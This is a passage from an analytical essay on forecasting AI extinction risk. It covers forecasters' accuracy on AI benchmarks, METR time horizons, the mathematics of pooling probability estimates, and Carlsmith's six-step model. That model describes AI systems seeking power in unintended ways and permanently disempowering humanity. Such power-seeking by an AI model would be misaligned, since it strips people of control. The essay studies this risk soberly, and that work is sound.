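These respondents were much more worried than most AI researchers. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half of them expected such AI by 2030. Their median forecasts were very close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

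These results don't show that worried people forecast AI better than skeptics, because no group of skeptics answered the same questions, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant. An accurate median also doesn't show that individuals were well calibrated, since their errors may have canceled out.

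Forecasters who expect fast progress can also overestimate it. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 85% by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72% at the start.

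The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a newer comparison between experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's "80% time horizon," a measure from the testing organization METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert would need for a task that a model is expected to complete successfully 80% of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

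According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts left room for very little further progress during the rest of the year.

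Again, extending the trend would probably have worked better. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to more than six hours by the end of December.

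Later estimates point in the same direction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses attempts to extend METR's chart to newer models using a general index of AI ability, and its figures imply 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours by fall 2026. The upper end would exceed eight hours, which the median expert expected AI to reach in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. But these are extrapolations, and METR's own measurements are imprecise too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours (at 50% reliability), with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few remained that could show the limits of its abilities.

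Naam cites the extrapolations to argue that they exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Real tasks inside AI companies are messier than benchmark tasks. By Naam's calculation from the companies' own data, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam finds a gap of 33 to 41 times between benchmark and real tasks. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone familiar with it might finish up to ten times faster, but this explains only part of the gap.

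METR's latest tests also suggest that progress is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Forecasters have clearly underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can grade. It is harder to say whether they have underestimated progress towards AI that could act independently in the world, which is the kind of progress that matters most for extinction.

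### From faster progress to a higher risk

An error about AI progress affects an estimate of extinction only through a second judgment, which is how dangerous AI would be if it did progress quickly. With two possible speeds, the overall risk is:

P(extinction) = P(fast) × P(extinction if fast) + P(slow) × P(extinction if slow)

Suppose a skeptic gives fast AI progress a 10% chance and puts the risk of extinction at 1% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow. The skeptic's overall estimate is 0.19%. If new evidence raises the chance of fast progress to 60%, that estimate more than triples to 0.64%, which is still below 1%. A worried person who also starts with a 10% chance of fast progress, but puts the risk at 20% if it is fast and 1% if it is slow, would go from 2.9% to 12.4%. The same evidence leaves them further apart, because the gap between their estimates grows from 2.7 to 11.8 percentage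 points and the worried person's estimate goes from about 15 times the skeptic's to about 19 times.

When the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only about fourfold, to 1%. So even if they were completely wrong to doubt that it would arrive by then, correcting that mistake would, by their own answers, raise their estimate to no more than 1%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

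But someone who was wrong about the speed of progress may also have reason to doubt their view of the danger. Many skeptics relied on the same rule of thumb for both judgments, that the world usually changes slowly and dramatic predictions usually fail. If the rule failed for AI progress, they should trust it less as a reason to think advanced AI will probably be safe. Still, the rule worked well for forecasters on most of the 38 questions, and those who abandoned it for green hydrogen were too optimistic. Its failure on AI benchmarks is a reason to raise very low risk estimates, but we can't tell from it by how much.

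The AI Digest survey came closer to measuring danger when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give people without expert knowledge meaningful help in making such weapons. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance of a higher rating for models' ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. Three related questions are far too few to establish a bias. A catastrophe would also require much more than a higher rating, because somebody would have to use the ability and every defense would have to fail.

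Superforecasters' views on AI progress have changed since 2022. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The survey also repeated a question about AI's impact on society that 264 of the experts and superforecasters had answered nine months earlier. Within that group, superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as experts. If the two groups now expect similar progress, slower timelines can no longer explain why superforecasters would give a lower risk, and any remaining gap must come mainly from how dangerous they think advanced AI is.

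### When forecasters expect too much to happen

Resolved forecasts also show an error that would make estimates of extinction risk too high. Metaculus users have tended to overestimate the chance that a question will resolve yes. People usually write a question because something notable might happen, and yes usually means that it did. Users may therefore give too much weight to the dramatic possibility and too little to the many ways nothing much could change. Questions that resolve early because the event has happened add extra yes answers to the record, so the true bias may be larger than it looks.

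Suppose, to use invented figures, that events to which users give a 40% chance happen 30% of the time. The users' odds are then about 1.6 times too high. Applying the same correction to their 3% estimate for extinction or near-extinction from AI would lower it to about 2%. But an error measured on mid-range probabilities may be much larger, much smaller or even reversed near zero.

The evidence about AI questions in particular is weak. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which in 2021 found some inconclusive signs that users expected faster progress than occurred. It also cites a later analysis in which Metaculus did worse on some AI questions than on questions in general. Another check of yes-or-no questions about AI found that answering 50% every time would have produced a squared error only 19% higher than the Metaculus community's. Because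 the platform's accuracy on AI is so limited, we can infer little from its record about the direction of its errors.

Larger studies do not settle the matter either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that combining forecasts on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration. It also lists the favorite-longshot bias, in which bettors typically pay too much for very unlikely outcomes, among the best-established findings about betting markets. This bias is another reason to suspect that some small probabilities are too high.

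The same forecaster can make both kinds of error, underestimating how quickly AI will improve and overestimating how likely powerful AI is to kill everyone. In the AI Digest survey, respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue and overestimated the public's concern. Correcting only one of the errors could make an estimate of extinction risk less accurate.

Researchers sometimes correct experts' forecasts when they have a record of how earlier ones turned out. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, publishes experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for pessimism. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows both next to forecasts from AI systems. To adjust extinction forecasts the same way, researchers would need a set of past warnings about comparable events and a count of how many came true. The closest substitutes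 are predictions of smaller AI disasters, and most of the panel's forecasts of those have deadlines decades away.

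## The mathematics of combining probabilities

Combining a group's forecasts doesn't require a record of its past errors, as correcting them does, but when the probabilities are small, the result depends heavily on the formula. Suppose that five people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01%, 0.5%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.1%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.9%. The highest result is about seven times the lowest, almost as large as the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

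### Three formulas and five answers

The 5% is the median, or middle answer. The 13.1% is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which statisticians also call the linear pool:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.01% + 0.5% + 5% + 10% + 50%) / 5 = 13.1%

The 1.9% is the geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. We multiply everyone's odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability:

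O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

combined probability = O / (1 + O)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an ordinary average:

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −2.30 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The log-odds average −1.71, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 51, or a probability of 1.9%.

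If the most skeptical person's answer drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the median stays at 5% and the arithmetic mean at 13.1%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.8%. If the most worried person's answer rises from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 21.1%, but the geometric mean rises only to 3.0%. The arithmetic mean therefore depends mostly on the high answers, while the geometric mean can shift a lot when a skeptic replaces a very small answer with an even smaller one.

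One person's answer affects the geometric mean less in a larger group. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters answered this question. If one of them had divided their odds by 100 billion, the geometric mean would have fallen by only about a quarter. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, however large the group is.

Surveys contain many such answers. The ten made-up respondents from earlier had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%, but two of them said 0%, so the group's geometric mean of odds is zero. It becomes 4.4% if an analyst replaces each 0% with 0.1%, and 1.1% if the analyst uses one in a million instead.

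### The case for the geometric mean

Jaime Sevilla, who went on to lead Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because the arithmetic mean discards information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it one in 1,000. An insider estimate of one in 10,000 would be much stronger evidence against the event, yet the arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

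This works well if the insider can tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The experiments with question formats suggest that many people can't, so some of what the geometric mean preserves may be noise.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that noise can also distort the arithmetic mean, because errors near the ends of the probability scale have more room on one side than on the other. Suppose the best available estimate is 1%, but half the group gives odds ten times too high and the other half gives odds ten times too low. Their answers are 9.2% and 0.1%, which have an arithmetic mean of 4.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives exactly 1%. If people's estimates of extinction risk differ mainly because of errors like these, the arithmetic mean is too high.

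A more theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the estimates. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose the five people all learn something that is twice as likely to happen in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds. The geometric mean of their odds then doubles too, which raises the combined probability from 1.9% to 3.8%. Combining the original answers first and then doubling the odds also gives 3.8%.

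With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether we average or update first. If we average first, the 13.1% average becomes 23.2% after the update. If everyone updates first, the average of their new answers is 19.1%.

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how such an inconsistency could cost a group money. In its example, a company's board is split into two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these numbers. Both blocs consider the two outcomes independent, so both give a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory will succeed. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one does. Everyone on the board values the bet at about $20,600, so the board accepts.

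The anvil factory fails, so the bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a second bet for $18,000, which pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The board's average probability for this is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the board accepts again. It has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker could have made the same profit with the opposite bet.

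Alex Mennen, who makes the opposite case in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, has a good reply to such arguments: evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The bloc that was pessimistic about anvils gave their failure a 2/3 chance, twice the other bloc's estimate, so its opinion should now count double. That raises the board's probability for balloons from 1/2 to 5/9. The second bet is then worth only about $16,400, and the board turns it down. The same kind of reweighting removes the inconsistency for the five people, because the average comes to 23.2% in either order.

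The geometric mean also protects the board, but it would lead the board to refuse a bet that all its members want to take. If we apply it to the four combinations of success and failure, each gets a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. Every member of the board thinks that chance is 5/9.

This is an example of a general problem. Russell and colleagues prove that no formula can treat all members equally, treat all possibilities equally, update consistently on evidence and always keep a probability that everyone agrees on. The geometric mean's consistency with Bayes' rule is therefore an advantage, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the geometric mean is the best formula.

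### The case for the arithmetic mean

Suppose each of the five people relies on a different model of the future, exactly one model is right, and you have no idea which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 0.01%, a one-in-five chance that it is 0.5%, and so on. The rules of probability give an overall risk of 13.1%, the arithmetic mean of the five estimates. The 50% estimate contributes 10 of those 13.1 percentage points because it has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the low estimates can't cancel that contribution.

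Mennen also objects that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities for all possible outcomes that don't add up to 100%. For example, suppose exactly one of events A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

The discrepancy can be far larger for small risks. Take two forecasters who consider extinction from AI and extinction from all other causes. One gives AI 10% and everything else 0.1%, and the other gives the reverse. They agree that the total risk is 10.1%. If we combine their answers about each cause separately with the geometric mean and add the results, the total is 2.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 10.1% either way. (A similar choice arises when an estimate consists of several steps.)

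An analyst can rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives A, B and C one-third each. Mennen replies that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C. Sevilla first saw the example as support for the arithmetic mean, but withdrew this after deciding that a good method need not give the same answer when we merge outcomes. Even if that is acceptable in theory, anyone who reports both a total risk and its separate causes has to explain why the numbers don't add up.

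The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the geometric mean leads to bad decisions when the stakes are high. He imagines two surveyors inspecting a holiday rental. One puts the chance that the building will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which would make it seem safe to sleep there, but Ord would stay somewhere else.

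A commenter on Mennen's essay gives an example that favors the geometric mean instead. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

Both examples seem obvious only because we know enough about buildings and lotteries to see that the tenth lottery player is confused and that a competent surveyor can't be sure of a building to one part in ten trillion. For AI, people disagree about which of the extreme estimates is mistaken.

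Sometimes neither mean of the probabilities gives the right answer. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years, and the geometric mean of 1% implies 100 years. But if one of the experts is right and we don't know which, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years. We therefore have to calculate the lifespan implied by each expert's estimate before averaging.

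Sevilla accepts that the arithmetic mean is right for models that exclude each other, but prefers the geometric mean of odds for people who have already taken other views into account. The disagreement about AI is hard to classify by that test, though the different starting points of the skeptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 project look more like two rival models than two noisy estimates based on the same evidence. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

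The choice also depends on which errors matter. Eric Neyman, who studies the theory of forecasting, points out that each mean suits a different way of scoring. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Under squared error, the arithmetic mean of 30% improves your expected score by 0.04 over picking one expert at random, whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. Under that score, the geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to a probability of 25%, guarantees the largest improvement, 0.11.

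The difference between 0.01% and 1% is large under the logarithmic score but tiny under squared error. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction probably cares about that difference, but cares even more about the difference between 1% and 10%. Choosing between the two means by score alone therefore does not suit this decision well.

Ord's card example shows that both means can give the wrong answer. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to players A, B and C, one card each, and the king wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that C has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it. The right answer is 100%, but every kind of average gives 50%.

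Sevilla replies that the example depends on an unusual relationship between the two answers. Each additional forecast normally adds less than the one before, because it repeats some of what we already know, but here the second adds more. Before we hear from either forecaster, the best forecast is 1/3, with an expected squared error of 0.22. Hearing from A lowers the error to 0.17, and hearing from B as well lowers it to zero. Real forecasters seldom have information that complements each other's so completely. But the example does prove that the probabilities alone are not enough, and that we also need to know how the forecasters' information overlaps.

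*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and concludes that no single method of combining probabilities suits every occasion. It also considers reporting a range of probabilities instead of one number.

### Why the average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasters always agree or one of them gets all the weight.

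Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and an event is certain if both land heads, impossible if both land tails, and 50% likely if they differ. One forecaster sees only the first coin and another sees only the second. Each should say 75% after seeing heads and 25% after seeing tails, which makes both perfectly calibrated.

| Coins | Forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
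| Both heads | 75% and 75% | 75% | 100% |
| One of each | 75% and 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Both tails | 25% and 25% | 25% | 0% |

The average is underconfident. When both forecasters say 75%, each has allowed for the possibility that the other coin is tails. Both coins are heads, but the average is still 75%. The median and the geometric mean of odds give the same three results as the arithmetic mean here, so they are underconfident too.

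The general reason takes only a little algebra. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For any calibrated forecast p, the covariance of p with Y equals the variance of p. If q is the average of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂, then:

Cov(q, Y) = [Var(p₁) + Var(p₂)] / 2

Var(q) = [Var(p₁) + Var(p₂)] / 2 − Var(p₁ − p₂) / 4

If the average forecast q were calibrated, its covariance with the outcome would equal its variance. The variance is smaller whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, so outcomes vary more strongly with q than they would if q were calibrated. In the coin example, the covariance is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.03125, a ratio of 2. When the average forecast is 75%, which is 25 percentage points above the overall frequency of 50%, the true frequency is 100%, which is 50 points above it.

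The last term in the formula grows as the forecasters disagree more. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) likewise reports that the arithmetic mean tends toward underconfidence as a crowd becomes more diverse. Since people disagree so much about extinction from AI, one might conclude their average is badly underconfident.

That conclusion would need two more assumptions. The first is that each forecaster is calibrated, which nobody can check for extinction. If they are individually overconfident, averaging may correct that instead of creating a new error. The second concerns the overall frequency of similar events, which was 50% for the coins. An underconfident forecast is too close to that frequency, so if the frequency is very low, an underconfident average is too low as well.

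### Extremizing and where to start from

The usual remedy for an underconfident average is extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast further from some starting probability. How far to move it depends on what the forecasters know separately. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody flips one at random, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should think there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should be 2/3. If they each saw a different flip of the same coin land heads, it should be 4/5.

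We can turn this into a formula. Let b be the log-odds that everyone starts with. Each forecaster then adds the strength of their own evidence, e, so that forecaster i reports b + eᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew them all would believe:

b + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ = b + n × (average log-odds − b)

If everybody has seen the same evidence, there is nothing to add, and the average is already correct. Between these extremes, we replace n with a factor d, which is usually somewhere between 1 and n:

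combined log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

The two forecasters who saw separate flips start at odds of 1 to 1. Each flip doubles the odds, so their combined odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5.

The starting probability matters as much as the factor. In an example from Mennen's essay, two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, so the combined probability should be 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, so the combined probability should be 50%.

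In much of the earlier research, extremizing means moving a probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues argue that forecasters who know they are missing information move their answers toward 50%, and they use the formula pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ] to undo this. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, which is the same as setting b to zero and d to a. In a study of more than 2,000 recruits forecasting international events, the best value of a for the arithmetic mean was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. This fits their argument, because people who think they know most of what there is to know have less reason to move their answers toward 50%.

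*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

For extinction risk, this difference in definition can change the result by a factor of 100. The geometric mean of the five people's odds is 1.9%. Extremizing it by a factor of 1.5 gives:

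| Starting probability | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.004% | 30% |

The last row starts from the tournament participants' estimate of 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. If everyone really had started there, even an answer of 0.5% would mean that the person had found strong evidence of danger. Separate pieces of strong evidence add up, so the result would be 30% even though only one person in the group said more than 10%.

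No one can say which row is right, because skeptics and worried people don't share a starting point. For the same reason, it's unclear whether 0.01% or 50% is the bolder answer. Anyone who extremizes away from 50% out of habit is assuming that everyone started at 50% and then found reasons to lower their estimate.

### How much to extremize

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the safest way to combine estimates for someone who doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They assume the worst possible overlap, provided that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. The best approach they find is to average the estimates, then multiply the average's distance from the known starting value by a factor that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

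In one example, the economy usually grows by 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.33%. Multiplying the average's distance from 3% by, say, 1.5 gives a prediction of 0.5%.

Neyman and Roughgarden compare each method's improvement over the starting value with the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could make. With two experts, trusting one at random achieves 50% of that possible improvement in the worst case, averaging achieves 71% and extremizing achieves 76%. With seven experts, the figures fall to 14%, 25% and 31%.

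The condition about diminishing information is essential. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, although their two bits together determine the answer. No formula can recover that answer from two forecasts of 50%. Even when the condition holds, no extremizing factor is right for every group. It is best not to extremize at all when the experts have identical information, and to extremize a lot when their information is independent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, presents the same results and again assumes that the aggregator knows the starting value.

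The theory is about estimates of quantities such as economic growth, judged by squared error. Sevilla suggested applying it to log-odds. Neyman warned that the meaning of the starting value is unclear for log-odds, and that the factor should ultimately be chosen using data. Neyman also suspects that one should extremize less when experts agree closely, because they probably share more information.

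Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters share a lot of information, the best combined forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average of their forecasts. This is a serious problem for extremizing estimates of AI risk, because many of the forecasters know the same arguments, and an argument should not count as new evidence each time someone repeats it.

### Scores on resolved questions

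The geometric mean has usually done better than the arithmetic mean on questions with known answers. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compares ways of combining forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. An extremized geometric mean of odds beat several widely used methods. The geometric mean without extremizing also beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

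*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) found that the best of the simpler methods was to correct each person's calibration and then average the log-odds. This reduced squared error by 26.7% compared with simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. Part of that improvement must come from the correction, which requires a track record for each forecaster.

Sevilla tested several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. Lower scores are better:

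| Method | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 from 50% | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

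Mennen had predicted that the geometric mean would do well on such data only because it usually gives more extreme results than the arithmetic mean. The forecasters had been underconfident, so almost any method that gave more extreme results would have improved their score. The table largely supports this, since the gap between the two means nearly disappears once each has the extremizing factor that suits it best.

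The best result came from extremizing from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes. That fits the theory that one should extremize from the base rate, though Sevilla could know the exact share only after the questions had resolved. How the forecasts were weighted mattered more than the choice of mean. When old and new forecasts were weighted equally, the geometric mean had a squared error of 0.130, worse than the arithmetic mean with more weight on recent forecasts.

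Extremizing too much can make a forecast much worse. In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 barely changed its squared error, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of 2.5 turns a forecast of 10% into about 0.4%. If the event then happens, the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.99, but the logarithmic score rises from 2.3 to 5.5. The logarithmic score is therefore more relevant for anyone worried about wrongly dismissing a disaster.

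The benefit of extremizing may not last either. Metaculus measured its community as 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards, so a factor that worked on the older questions would have been too large for the newer ones. A critic of extremizing chose the factor for each question using the previous 100 questions. Over the latest 200 or so, the results were almost the same as those of the plain geometric mean. Some factor would always have improved past forecasts, unless they were already perfectly calibrated. Metaculus users can also see the community's forecast before making their own, so they share more information and there is less to gain from extremizing.

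A newer study, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the direction of the error depends on the method. It examined 39 datasets in which people had sorted items such as images and comments into categories. The simplest method uses the share of votes as the probability, so if seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, the probability is 70%. These probabilities were underconfident, while those from more elaborate methods, which use a statistical model of people's errors, were overconfident.

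A likely reason is that such models treat people's errors as independent. When ten people who are each right 70% of the time vote seven to three, independent errors would give the majority a 97% chance of being right. That figure is too high if the same misleading phrase fooled several of them.

Singer and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which for two categories either moves them away from 50%, as extremizing does, or moves them toward it. Scaling alone reduced the average calibration error of vote counting only from 12.0 to 10.6 percentage points. Averaging the results of several methods before scaling reduced it to 8.5 points. Both corrections need a set of items with known answers. The people in these studies chose categories rather than forecasting future events, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to estimates of AI risk.

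None of these tests involved rare catastrophes. The questions were about elections, international events, topics that interest Metaculus users, and the content of texts and images. Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested their methods on loan defaults and defective used cars, which are less common, but those forecasts came from algorithms trained on large numbers of past cases.

The formulas differ most where nobody has tested them. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than 3 percentage points, but for the five people in the example they differ by a factor of seven. If forecasters disagreed in the same way on 50 independent questions, about seven of the events should happen if the arithmetic mean is right and about one if the geometric mean of odds is right. That difference is large enough to tell the two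 formulas apart fairly reliably. Researchers could look for such questions among smaller disasters, although a formula's success there would not prove that it works for extinction.

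## Estimates built from step-by-step models

Every method in the last section starts from people's overall probabilities and takes them as given. Researchers can also build an estimate from parts. They list the things that would all have to happen, give each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

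The rule is always correct, but an estimate goes wrong when the probabilities are wrong or when the outcome can happen in ways that aren't on the list.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example for AI covers a single scenario, in which people build AI systems that seek power and then lose control of them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070:

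| Step, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
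| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six steps were more likely than not, yet his estimate for all six happening is only about 5%. That estimate leaves out every other way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising it to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps.

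Small changes to the steps can double the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%, a difference of nearly seven times. Yet few people could say why a step deserves 40% and not 50%. A ten-point change matters most for the steps with the lowest probabilities. Raising the fifth step from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

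Other people have put their own numbers into the model. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports getting 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then about 4% after deciding the initial estimate for the fourth step was too low. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith that people would find remedies, but thought a difference of one or two percentage points was tiny compared with the uncertainty.

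### Whether long chains understate the risk

A common objection to step-by-step models is that people estimate the later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, an error often called the multiple-stage fallacy. By the fifth step, several worrying things have already come true, and anyone who doubted they would should have less faith in their remaining doubts.

Suppose you think advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to manage or dangerous. Each of six steps has a 50% probability if it is easy to manage and 95% if it is dangerous, so the first step has a probability of 72.5%. If you give all six steps 72.5%, the probability that they all happen is 14.5%. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is dangerous, so the probability should rise with each step, reaching 93% for the sixth. The correct total is 37.5%.

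People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Six steps of 80% multiply to 26%, so a person who never goes above 80% cannot reach a higher total, whatever they believe about the risk. A total of 50% requires about 89% for each step. Someone who picked six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% would get a total of 1.6% on average. A low total is therefore weak evidence of low risk unless the person had good reasons for the individual numbers.

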